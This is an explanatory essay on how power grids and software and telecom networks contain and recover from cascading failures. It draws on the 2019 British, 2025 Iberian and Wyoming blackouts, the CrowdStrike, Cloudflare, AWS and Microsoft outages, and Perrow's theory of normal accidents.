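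Manual work is the most general backup, since people can handle faults that nobody predicted, but it is slow and expensive. NATS estimated that matching 80% of the automatic system's capacity would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year. Manual entry would pay for itself if it prevented one failure like the 2023 one every seven to nine years. But NATS also expected more typing errors, and the panel agreed that the plan was not justified on safety or cost grounds. It recommended the smaller step of having skilled engineers on site at busy times. On the day of the failure, the engineer who could fully restart the system was at home and took an hour and a half to arrive.

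### What N-1 leaves out

The N-1 rule covers single losses because planners can test them all. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single losses to check, but 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Planners therefore choose the combinations they think most dangerous, such as two circuits on the same towers. European operators must consider dangerous combinations with a common cause, but may leave out simultaneous losses with unrelated causes. Even the combinations planners study are hard to model. ITC Holdings (2023), a US grid company, calls accurate simulation of a cascade "extremely difficult" and, as a rule of thumb, assumes a cascade if three or more further components trip after the first event.

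Bad weather makes simultaneous losses much more likely. In February 2021 a freeze in Texas disabled hundreds of generating units within days. The European guideline requires operators to add a combination of losses to their list when weather makes it significantly more likely. NERC's standard includes hurricanes, wildfires and successful cyberattacks among its extreme events. If a study shows that one of these events would cause a cascade, planners must evaluate ways to reduce the danger, but the standard does not require them to build anything. The National Academies committee concluded that a grid designed only to meet standard reliability criteria at the lowest cost will usually not be resilient enough.

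The rule is also limited to the high-voltage network, and most local networks have a single supply. It does not cover customers' own equipment, such as Heathrow's internal network, which took hours to reconfigure by hand.

Backup equipment can also disturb the grid. In July 2024, a line fault in Northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips, and about 60 data centres switched to their own backup power at almost the same time. This left the grid with 1,500 megawatts more supply than demand, and control-room staff had to bring the voltage back down. Each data centre was protecting its own computers, much as each protective switch in a cascade protects its own line. NERC's planning standard treats the loss of a large load as an extreme event, so planners are not required to make the grid withstand it.

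## How a power grid stops a spreading failure

The purpose of the N-1 rule is to keep a cascade from starting. If one starts anyway, a grid has further defences that limit the damage. They are probably the most developed example of the third premise, that engineers build infrastructure to contain failures and to reverse them. They act roughly in this order:

| Defence | When it acts | What it does |
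|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Within about a tenth of a second | Disconnect a faulty line or machine |
| Generator response | From the first instant, at full strength within about 30 seconds | Makes up for lost supply |
| Automatic load shedding | A fraction of a second after the frequency crosses a threshold | Cuts off some customers to save the rest |
| Islanding | Within seconds | Splits the grid into separate parts |
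| Manual orders | After some minutes | Change power flows or cut off more customers |
| Black start | Over hours | Restarts a dead grid from power stations that need no outside electricity |

### Relays and generators

A relay measures the current and voltage on a line, and if they cross a preset limit, it signals a circuit breaker to open. The relay and breaker can clear a short circuit in about a tenth of a second. If the breaker jams, backup relays open the breakers around it a few tenths of a second later, which stops the fault but disconnects more of the grid.

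When a power station disconnects, the grid is short of supply and its frequency falls. The frequency is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, and it depends on how fast the generators turn. When they supply less than customers use, the missing energy comes out of their rotation, so they slow down. Engineers calculate how fast the frequency falls at first with this formula:

df/dt = f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

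Here df/dt is the rate at which the frequency falls, in hertz per second, f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost supply, and S is the total rated capacity of the running generators. The inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds those generators could deliver their full output from their rotational energy alone. The 2 comes from the fact that this energy depends on the square of the speed, so a machine that slows by 1% loses about 2% of its energy.

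If a 50-hertz grid with 30 gigawatts of generators and an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds suddenly loses 3 gigawatts of generation, its frequency starts to fall at 50 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.6 hertz a second. At that rate it reaches 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds.

The remaining generators respond by opening their steam, gas or water valves, which takes several seconds. Batteries respond faster. Operators in continental Europe keep 3 gigawatts of reserve that must be fully active within 30 seconds. That would be too slow for the 30-gigawatt grid, but it is fast enough for theirs because the shared grid is so large. With ten times the generating capacity, the same loss would lower the frequency a tenth as fast, which would give the reserve time to stop the fall.

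### Load shedding

Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. Relays in local substations do this automatically when the frequency drops below set thresholds. In continental Europe the cuts start at 49 hertz, and by 48 hertz they should have removed almost half of all demand. Below about 47.5 hertz, power stations disconnect to protect their turbines, and the grid blacks out.

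Suppose the 30-gigawatt grid is serving 30 gigawatts of demand, and its relays cut 5% of demand when the frequency falls to 49 hertz and another 5% at 48.8. Each cut takes 0.2 seconds. The first takes effect 1.8 seconds after the loss and removes 1.5 gigawatts, half the shortage, so the frequency then falls half as fast. The second removes the other half, and the frequency stops falling at about 48.7 hertz, 2.2 seconds after the loss. A tenth of customers have lost power, and the others may not have noticed anything.

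Without the cuts, the frequency would fall below 47.5 hertz after four seconds. No control room operator could notice the alarm, work out what had happened, choose whom to cut off and send the order in that time, so engineers make the decisions years in advance, when they set the thresholds and choose the districts. Such a scheme can only deal with the kinds of failure its designers had in mind.

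### Islands, manual orders and black start

If the generators in one part of a grid fall out of step with those in another, large currents surge back and forth between them. Relays on the connecting lines then open the breakers, separating the parts into islands. This keeps the disturbance from spreading, but an island keeps running only if its supply and demand are nearly balanced, or if load shedding and generator response can quickly balance them.

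Control-room staff can act on problems that develop over minutes, for example by ordering local power companies to cut off customers. The US grid operator SPP gave such an order when it could not bring enough power into one area, partly because power stations and lines there were out of service for maintenance. According to the American Public Power Association, no other measure would have given enough relief. Staff in Texas did the same on a far larger scale in February 2021.

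If everything else fails, the operator has to restart a dead grid. Most large power stations need electricity from the grid to run their pumps and controls before they can generate any. The restart, called a black start, begins at stations that can start without it, often hydroelectric ones. Staff use one of these to energise a line to a larger station, start that station, and connect customers in small blocks so that demand never gets far ahead of supply. They build up several separate powered areas, called islands, then match their frequencies and join them. Long lines with few customers push the voltage up, so a new island can easily trip and go dead again.

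### Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52 lightning struck a power line north of London. Relays cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, and the line was back in service about 20 seconds later. But an offshore wind farm, a gas-fired power station and many small generators cut their output or disconnected in response to the disturbance. The grid lost nearly 1,900 megawatts in all. The operator held about 1,000 megawatts of fast reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected.

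The frequency had begun to recover when another unit at the gas-fired station tripped. A little over a minute after the lightning, the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, Britain's first threshold for disconnecting customers, and relays cut off about 1.1 million of them. The frequency returned to normal within five minutes of the lightning, and local companies reconnected everyone within about 45 minutes.

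Load shedding saved the grid, but it gave less relief than planned because cutting off a district also disconnects its solar panels and other small generators. Ofgem later put the net relief at only about 350 megawatts.

Although the power failure was limited in extent and duration, it left some train passengers stuck for hours. Software shut down about 60 electric trains of one family when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, even though the tracks still had power. Drivers could restart only about half of them, and the rest needed a technician with a laptop.

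### Wyoming, 13 November 2025

Islanding went worse in the western United States. *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), a report by NERC and WECC, which oversees the reliability of the western grid, describes what happened after the utility PacifiCorp switched off a 500-kilovolt line for planned work. Wyoming produces about 12 times as much energy as it uses, and much of the surplus shifted to one other large line, where the voltage collapsed. Relays disconnected that line within 0.4 seconds and 13 more lines in the next 0.3 seconds. This left north-eastern Wyoming and part of South Dakota as an island, cut off from the rest of the grid.

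The island had far too much generation. At one power station the frequency rose to 62.76 hertz, and its units tripped. Load shedding also began, but the island lost all power within six seconds of the switching. About 250,000 customers lost power, some for as long as 9.5 hours. The rest of the western grid lost more than 4,800 megawatts of supply, about 120% of the loss operators plan for, but kept running. Batteries provided much of the response that returned its frequency to normal in about six minutes.

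Nobody could have intervened during those six seconds, but staff had all morning to prevent the failure. An automatic scheme would have cut wind generation when the line opened, but PacifiCorp's staff, following the company's manual, had raised its trigger setting so that it would not act during the switching. They then relied on software that checks whether the grid can survive the next loss. It reported no problem because nobody had enabled its low-voltage alarms when the equipment entered service in 2020. The regional coordinator's software did show low voltages, but the coordinator's staff doubted the result because the software had failed to solve about 64 cases in that area in two months.

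### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Load shedding is meant for a shortage of power, which is what Britain had, but the Iberian blackout began with excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The final report, *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (March 2026), calls the blackout the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

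Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a grid, but voltage varies from place to place. It depends largely on *reactive power*, which is energy that flows back and forth between lines and equipment in every cycle without doing any work. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which pushes the voltage up unless something absorbs it. Generators can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that staff connect to the grid.

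Each of these means of control was weak in Spain that day:

- Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When a plant cut its output it absorbed less, and the voltage rose.
- Conventional power stations had to adjust to the voltage, but the reactive power of several large ones reached the required value less than 75% of the time. The rules set no standard for how fast they had to react and no economic consequence for falling short.
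- Staff switched the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, partly because staff had disconnected some when the voltage was low a few minutes earlier. They did not have time to connect the rest.

Spain also left little or no margin between the highest voltage it permitted and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt lines below 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

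In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French staff calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage.

The collapse took 27 seconds from the first large trip:

- 12:32:57. A transformer near Granada tripped because of high voltage, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of wind and solar power.
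- 12:33:16. Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, taking 727 megawatts.
- 12:33:17. Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, taking 928 megawatts.
- 12:33:19. The peninsula began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding started.
- 12:33:21. Relays opened the alternating-current lines to France.
- 12:33:24. The direct-current link to France stopped, and both national grids were dead.

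Every plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. Some should have stayed connected; Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten of the trips broke the rules. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) gives the voltage on the grid side of the Granada transformer as 417.9 kilovolts, within even the stricter European limit.

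The cascade was also too fast for its high voltage to count as a violation on the European scale for classifying incidents, which requires high voltage to last more than 30 seconds. Spanish voltages stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the panel's final report reprinted on the blog gruizlegal (2026).

The grid had passed its N-1 checks that morning, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). The first large loss, 355 megawatts, was about 1% of the peninsula's demand. The checks presumably assumed that other plants would stay connected at voltages that in fact tripped them.

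### Why load shedding could not help

The load-shedding schemes in both countries worked as designed. As the frequency fell to 48 hertz, relays disconnected pumps and then ordinary customers. But high voltage had caused the power shortage, and disconnecting customers doesn't lower voltage. It can even raise it by leaving the lines more lightly loaded. The US research institute EPRI makes this point in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026).

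In the panel's simulations, the peninsula still fell out of step with Europe when its generators had more rotational energy, so more inertia would not have prevented the cascade either. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented it.

The companies disagree about who should have provided voltage control. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's high-voltage grid, argues that static equipment cannot make up for the continuous adjustment that certain power stations were required to provide. EPRI points to the operator's choices. On the day of the blackout, the number of scheduled power stations able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025, and staff made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, which can make the state of the grid hard to track. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of the largest Spanish generating companies, paid for EPRI's work. The panel did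 not assign blame, but its list of causes supports part of each side's case.

### Restarting the peninsula

According to ENTSO-E (2025), the first line from France to Spain was live again at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the link from Morocco was live at 13:04. Meanwhile, hydroelectric stations in Spain began black starts, which don't need power from the grid, and by 15:30 eight electrical islands were running.

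Portugal's only land connection is with Spain, so it had to restart its grid alone. Its two black-start stations failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, Spanish time. Restoration sped up after 18:36, when a line from Spain came back. The Portuguese high-voltage grid was fully restored at 00:22 and the Spanish one at about 04:00. By 07:00, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), 99.95% of Spanish demand was being met again.

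Black starts also failed in several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, so staff had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Telephone systems failed at local network companies and power stations, and small solar plants that nobody could control upset the balance of the new islands. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the CNMC, Spain's energy regulator, called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had ever tested the whole process. Some of the stations in the restart plans were not available on the day.

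### Did containment fail or hold?

The grid's protections failed in Spain and Portugal. Both countries lost all their demand, about 31,500 megawatts, and more than 50 million people had no power. Relays, generators and load shedding all acted, but none stopped the cascade, and some relays drove it by disconnecting plants that the grid needed. Load shedding met its requirements, but those requirements did not cover this kind of failure.

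Relays on the French border disconnected the Iberian grid within about two seconds of it falling out of step with the continental grid. France lost 7 megawatts of demand, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. The grid beyond the border was still running and helped restart the Iberian grid, which is a large part of why the blackout lasted less than a day.

Both readings are correct, but the second supports the third premise less than it seems to. Spain has few lines to France and was scheduled to send only 1,000 megawatts across the border, a third of what continental operators can replace within 30 seconds. The rest of Europe could easily do without that power. A collapse in the middle of the continent, where countries have many more connections, would be a much harder test.

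The 2025 separation did not help the Iberian Peninsula itself, because the cascade was already too far advanced. The peninsula had survived a separation of about an hour in July 2021, when some customers lost power but the grid suffered no major damage, according to ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe*.

The causes may not be confined to Spain. Power Magazine reports that the panel found them remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe. If plants in several countries have badly chosen protection settings, high voltage could start cascades in more than one place, and opening the lines between countries would not prevent that. How quickly Spain recovered also depended on how far the failure spread. If France had lost power too, Spain would have had to rely on black starts, several of which failed.

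### What has changed since

The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them. Spain has acted on some of them, starting before the final report came out.

The panel wants generators to respond to the voltage instead of absorbing reactive power in a fixed proportion. In June 2025 the regulator approved rules that let wind and solar plants do this by following real-time instructions from Red Eléctrica (CNMC, 2026). The service began on 17 March 2026, three days before the final report. Plants with about 6.7 gigawatts of capacity had qualified by mid-February, according to pv magazine. By late October, 15 gigawatts out of a possible 32.5 had qualified (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*). Taking part is voluntary, but a July 2026 text in Spain's official gazette calls for a review of whether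 it should remain so (BOE, 2026).

The panel also wants plants to change their output more smoothly. Urgent rules published in BOE (2025) the previous October already require some plants to follow preset ramps instead of changing output in sudden steps. Red Eléctrica has also kept more gas-fired stations running to steady the voltage. This costs more, but the need for it is falling as wind and solar plants take over some of the voltage control.

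Preparations for restarting the grid are further behind. The panel recommends realistic black-start tests at least every three years. RTVE's *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened a case against Spain in October 2026 for failing to update its blackout response plan, which was due in January.

The panel also asked regulators to use penalties and incentives to make companies comply. In December 2026 the CNMC was preparing its first fines over the blackout. These are for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Three cases concern very serious infringements, and the companies involved include Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras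 sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

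## How software and telephone networks limit and undo a bad change

Large outages in computing and telephone networks often start with a deliberate change, such as a software update or a new router setting. The operator has an advantage over a grid company because staff can usually go back to the previous version, which worked. But a bad update can reach all of the operator's machines worldwide within seconds.

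Engineers limit the damage from a bad change mainly by releasing changes in stages, reversing the ones that fail, dividing the system into independent parts, stopping requests to a service that isn't responding, and letting a service lose some functions to keep the essential ones.

### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged rollout, the operator releases a change to a small share of machines first and to more only if nothing breaks. Suppose the stages are 1%, 10% and 100% of machines, and each of the first two has a 90% chance of revealing a fault. A bad change then has a 90% chance of stopping at 1% of machines, a 9% chance of stopping at 10%, and a 1% chance of reaching them all. The expected share of machines affected is:

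0.9 × 1% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 100% = 2.8%

Without stages it would be 100%.

This assumes that the second stage has an independent chance of catching whatever the first one missed. But some faults appear only under conditions that neither stage includes. If one bad change in ten has such a fault and always reaches every machine, the expected share rises to 12.5%, and more stages would barely lower it. Staging is also slow, because each stage has to run long enough for a fault to appear.

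Before its 2024 outage, CrowdStrike released some of its changes in stages. Customers could choose to run a slightly older version of its security software, which watches Windows computers for signs of attack. But CrowdStrike sent the data files that describe new kinds of attack to all machines at once. It wanted to respond to new threats "at operational speed", according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*.

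CrowdStrike released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 (CrowdStrike 2024). The file called for 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had passed the file because that software was also built for 21 inputs. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of machines, it would almost certainly have noticed the problem.

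### Configuration and data that skip the stages

CrowdStrike later stressed that such a file "is configuration data; it is not code", as The Hacker News (2024) reports. Many operators make the same distinction, releasing new code in stages but sending settings and data everywhere at once. They do this partly because these changes are frequent and often urgent, and partly because a data file doesn't look like it could crash a program.

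Google had a similar outage in June 2025. Two weeks earlier it had added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to its cloud is allowed. Google released the feature region by region, according to the incident report that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes. But the faulty code ran only when it processed a certain kind of policy, and none arrived during the rollout. On 12 June Google added one that contained blank fields. Its systems copied the policy worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

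Google had not put the new code behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a function on for some regions before others, but it had included an off switch, according to a copy of the report posted by Ventrata. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had deployed the switch within 40, according to Cyber Security News.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had two outages of this type in three weeks. On 18 November 2025 a change to a database doubled the size of a file that its software uses to detect bots. The larger file went to machines across the network and crashed the software, which had a limit on the file's size. Staff first suspected an attack, then stopped distributing the file and restored an earlier version, according to *Massive Cloudflare outage was triggered by file that suddenly doubled in size*. The worst of the outage lasted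 about two hours and ten minutes.

On 5 December Cloudflare gradually released a change to protect its customers from a serious flaw in widely used web software. Staff also turned off an internal testing tool, and that second change went to the whole network at once, as Cyber Daily explains. The second change triggered an old bug in one version of Cloudflare's software. According to Cloudflare (2025), customers accounting for about 28% of the web traffic it handles were affected until staff reversed the change 25 minutes later.

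After the second outage, Cloudflare prioritized a plan it called "Code Orange: Fail Small" (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare says it has since built a tool, Snapstone, that gives configuration changes the same staged release and automatic rollback as code. The company had another outage in February 2026, when a cleanup job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the job withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, a quarter of those in the affected service, and that the outage lasted six hours.

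### Going back to the last working version

A rollback returns a system to its last working version after a bad change. Software can do this automatically by comparing the error rate on updated machines with the rate on the others and reversing the update if the updated machines do worse. For a rollback to work, the operator must still have the old version and be able to reach the machines.

CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but the computers that had already crashed could not download the correction. CrowdStrike's program loads early when Windows starts, so these computers crashed again before they could connect. Someone had to start most of them in a special mode and delete the file, often in person. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% were back online ten days later. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel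 File 291* (2024) reports that the company has since added more release stages and checks for these files.

Even when staff can reach the machines, a rollback may take hours. In October 2025 a software defect let a faulty configuration into the service that directs web traffic to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Staff blocked further changes, then restored the "last known good" version in phases, because restoring every machine at once might have overloaded the first ones to recover. The outage lasted about eight hours, according to CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage*.

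Going back to an earlier version of a program also does not restore the data the program has changed. On 13 November 2026, computers at the backup site of Workday, which makes payroll software, unexpectedly wrote to its live databases and left inconsistent records, according to *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026). Going back to an earlier version would not have corrected those records.

### Dividing the system into cells

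Operators can also run several independent copies of a system, called cells, each serving some of the customers. Suppose any of eight servers can take any customer's request, and one customer sends a request that crashes every server that receives it. Repeated attempts can crash all eight. If the operator instead divides the servers into four cells of two, only a quarter of customers lose service.

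A cleverer arrangement gives each customer two of the eight servers, spreading customers evenly across the 28 possible pairs. Only about one customer in 28 then shares both servers with the customer who caused the crash, and the others still have at least one that works. Amazon uses this method in part of its cloud business, AWS.

AWS also divides its cloud into regions, and this limited a serious outage in October 2025. The fault was in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB's servers through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how automated updates erased the address in the Northern Virginia region:

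1. One program regularly drew up a new list of servers. Three copies of a second program, which ran independently so that one could fail safely, put the lists into effect.
2. One copy was running unusually late. It had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it finished, another copy had put a much newer list into effect.
3. The late copy overwrote the newer list with its old one.
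4. The other copy then deleted old lists, including the one now in use. That left no addresses at all, and no copy could install a new list.

Staff had to repair the address by hand and finished 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. The redundant copies caused the failure by interfering with one another, although each was doing its normal job.

Most of the damage stayed in Northern Virginia, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. But some functions in other regions depended on Northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries anywhere in the world because Redshift checked their logins in Virginia.

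Cells help only customers who spread their systems across more than one. In October 2026 a cable fault cut the main power supply to one of the three zones in Google's London region, and faulty control logic delayed the return of power. Haranas reports that services for banks, courts and hospitals failed for about six hours.

### Circuit breakers and the problem of retries

When a service slows down, the programs that use it usually try again, and the extra requests slow it further. Suppose a request passes through three programs on its way to a database, and each makes up to three attempts. One customer's click can then produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to a database that is already overloaded.

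A software circuit breaker prevents this by blocking requests after too many have failed and immediately returning an error or a stored answer instead. After a pause, it lets a few requests through and resumes normal traffic if they succeed. Programs can also wait longer after each failed attempt, varying the wait randomly so that they don't all retry at once.

Google's Service Control lacked such random delays. When its copies restarted together, they overloaded the database that held the policies, according to a besthub.dev summary of Google's report. Recovery in the worst-hit region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

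AWS had a worse version of the problem after it repaired the DynamoDB address. A program that manages its physical servers had to register all of them again. There were so many that registrations expired before the program could finish, and it kept starting over. Staff had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited new work and restarted some of the machines running the program, and registration finished about three hours after the address repair.

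By then, network settings for new servers were badly delayed. Automatic health checks treated servers that had not received their settings as faulty and removed working capacity from service. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., nearly ten hours into the outage. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity the checks can remove. The relays in Spain similarly disconnected power stations that the grid needed.

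A similar flood appears to have grounded flights across the United States on 13 November 2026. The aviation regulator's telecommunications network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Hochstein reports that the leading explanation was a new router at one site in El Dorado, Arkansas. One new router is about as small as a first stage can be, but its effects spread beyond that site.

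### Keeping the essential functions

Graceful degradation means losing some functions or quality while essential service continues. During the AWS outage, for example, customers had trouble starting new servers, but the ones already running stayed up.

Engineers must decide in advance what a program should do when something it needs is missing. Cloudflare's software could have let visitors through without checking whether they were bots, or kept using the previous file. Google's could have accepted requests without checking quotas, which the company promised to make possible after the outage. Any of these choices would have let in some unwanted traffic for an hour or two, which is much better than turning everyone away. In air traffic control, stopping may be safer than continuing with bad data, as NATS argued about its flight plans.

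Wrong responses are harder for software to handle than missing ones. AWS had designed its customer-support site to keep working if an account system failed to respond. During the outage, that system instead returned invalid data, and the site blocked legitimate customers from managing their support cases for almost three hours.

### When staff lose the tools they need for the repair

On 4 October 2021, Facebook staff ran a command to measure spare capacity on the network connecting its data centres. The command instead disconnected all of them. A checking program should have blocked it, but the program had a bug.

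Facebook's DNS servers withdrew from the internet whenever they lost contact with the data centres, so that if one server had a bad connection, users would reach another. In one outage, all of them lost contact, so they all withdrew, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours.

Staff could not reverse the command remotely because they needed the broken network to do it, and the DNS failure had disabled many of their internal tools. Santosh Janardhan, who ran Facebook's infrastructure, wrote afterwards that engineers had to go to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. Once the network was back, they restored services gradually to avoid a sudden surge in power use. They had practised recovering from the loss of a data centre, but never from the loss of the whole network.

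The Canadian telephone company Rogers had a longer outage on 8 July 2022. While upgrading its core network, staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the central routers, and the excess crashed them. Rogers ran its mobile, home internet and landline services over the same core, so more than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for about a day. Interac, the national debit-card network, also stopped working. Many Rogers customers could not call emergency services because their phones stayed connected to Rogers masts instead of switching to another company's network.

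Xona Partners, a consultancy that investigated for Canada's telecommunications regulator, found that Rogers staff managed the core network through a network that depended on it, so they could not see what had gone wrong. They also relied on Rogers phones to talk to one another. Both companies could have shortened their outages with a separate connection for repairs, and Rogers has since built one.

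Rogers had also split the upgrade into seven phases. It first rated the work as high risk, but its software lowered the rating as each phase succeeded. By the sixth phase, which caused the outage, the rating was "low". The first five successes were weak evidence that the sixth phase would be safe, because it involved a different change.

### A fault that stayed hidden for three months

Staging can miss a defect, as the best-documented large software outage of 2026 shows. On 12 November many customers around the world lost access to Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, and had trouble with Teams and other programs. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a defect in the gateway servers that pass traffic to Exchange.

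Microsoft had introduced the defect in a July update, which ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Under heavy load, parts of a Windows program got stuck waiting for one another until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had focused its load tests on machines with fewer cores, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026).

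Three ordinary conditions then coincided. Nearly 14% of the gateway servers were out of service, leaving each of the others with about 16% more work; Teams had switched its traffic to the same gateways; and it was the busiest time of day in North America. When the first servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to the rest, just as the load from a tripped power line shifts to the remaining lines. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

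Spiker (2026) reports in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that Microsoft's rollback tools could not quickly remove a change that was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the old code. Waiting traffic also overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted, so staff took them out of service in large groups, installed the update and brought them back slowly.

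The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to Redmond's *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026). Teams and file storage recovered sooner because Microsoft could move them to other gateways, but it had no such alternative for Exchange. Some emails never arrived, as Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports.

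### They all ended, and operators published fixes

People who expect failures to stay bounded have a good reply to this list. Every outage on it ended, most of them within a day, and the operators explained what had gone wrong and what they would change. The record supports them on duration, though removing the cause was often the quicker part of the work:

| Outage | Time to reverse, bypass or repair the fault | Time until service was mostly normal |
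|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Google, June 2025 | 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes, and longer for some products |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | 10 days |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14½ hours |

Like most blackouts, these outages were short largely because the equipment survived. Staff also had a working version to return to, or could write one, and they could eventually get to the machines. An attack or accidental fault that erased data and backups would remove some of these advantages.

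Operators have a much weaker record of limiting how far a fault spreads. CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare each sent a fault around the world before anyone could stop it, and even an outage of a few hours can do harm. The Microsoft outage disrupted hospitals, police departments and the Japanese government's computer systems, according to reports collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026).

Some of the fixes are substantial. AWS turned off the faulty address automation worldwide until it could repair it, and Cloudflare's Snapstone addresses the configuration changes that caused its two outages in 2025. But a fix for one fault may do little about the next. Between November 2020 and October 2025, AWS published summaries of six major events, five of them in Northern Virginia. That region is its largest, so it would probably have the largest share of serious outages even if AWS learned from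 every one. Microsoft's repairs will continue into 2027, and some have no date yet, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

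## The opposing view that rare, very large failures are built in

People who hold the opposing view accept that every large failure so far has ended, but they expect some future failure to be far larger, however hard operators try to prevent it. They base this on a theory about why accidents happen in complicated systems and on the statistics of past blackouts.

### Normal accidents

The theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argues that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties:

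- *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and staff cannot quickly understand. This is likely when parts share a power supply, when there are feedback loops, or when instruments show a condition only indirectly.
- *Tight coupling* means that one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes. A failure can then spread before anyone stops it.

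A system that is only complex or only tightly coupled is safer than one that is both. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* uses a dam as an example of a tightly coupled but simple system, where staff can understand a failure even if they can't stop it. Its example of a complex but loosely coupled system is a university, where someone else can take an absent teacher's class. When a system has both properties, several small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from the design of the system, even if it is very rare.

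At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and staff made things worse by responding as they had been trained to. More than half of the reactor core melted, and all of it might have if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what the others had missed.

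The Spanish grid had both properties on 28 April 2025. Staff calmed the power swings with measures that also raised the voltage, the kind of interaction Perrow has in mind. The collapse then took 27 seconds.

Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding alarms, backups and automatic protection. Perrow objects that each addition is another part that can fail or interact with the others. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025 also fits his argument, because redundant copies of a program together erased an address that none of them would have erased alone. But a backup that prevents a hundred failures and causes one is still worth having. Perrow's argument is a good reason to think that safeguards cannot reduce the risk to zero, but a much weaker reason to think that they increase it.

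Perrow also doubts that an organisation can have both central and local control, though he thinks a system that is complex and tightly coupled needs both. Tight coupling requires central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time for discussion. Complexity requires local control, because only the staff on the spot can make sense of an unexpected combination of failures.

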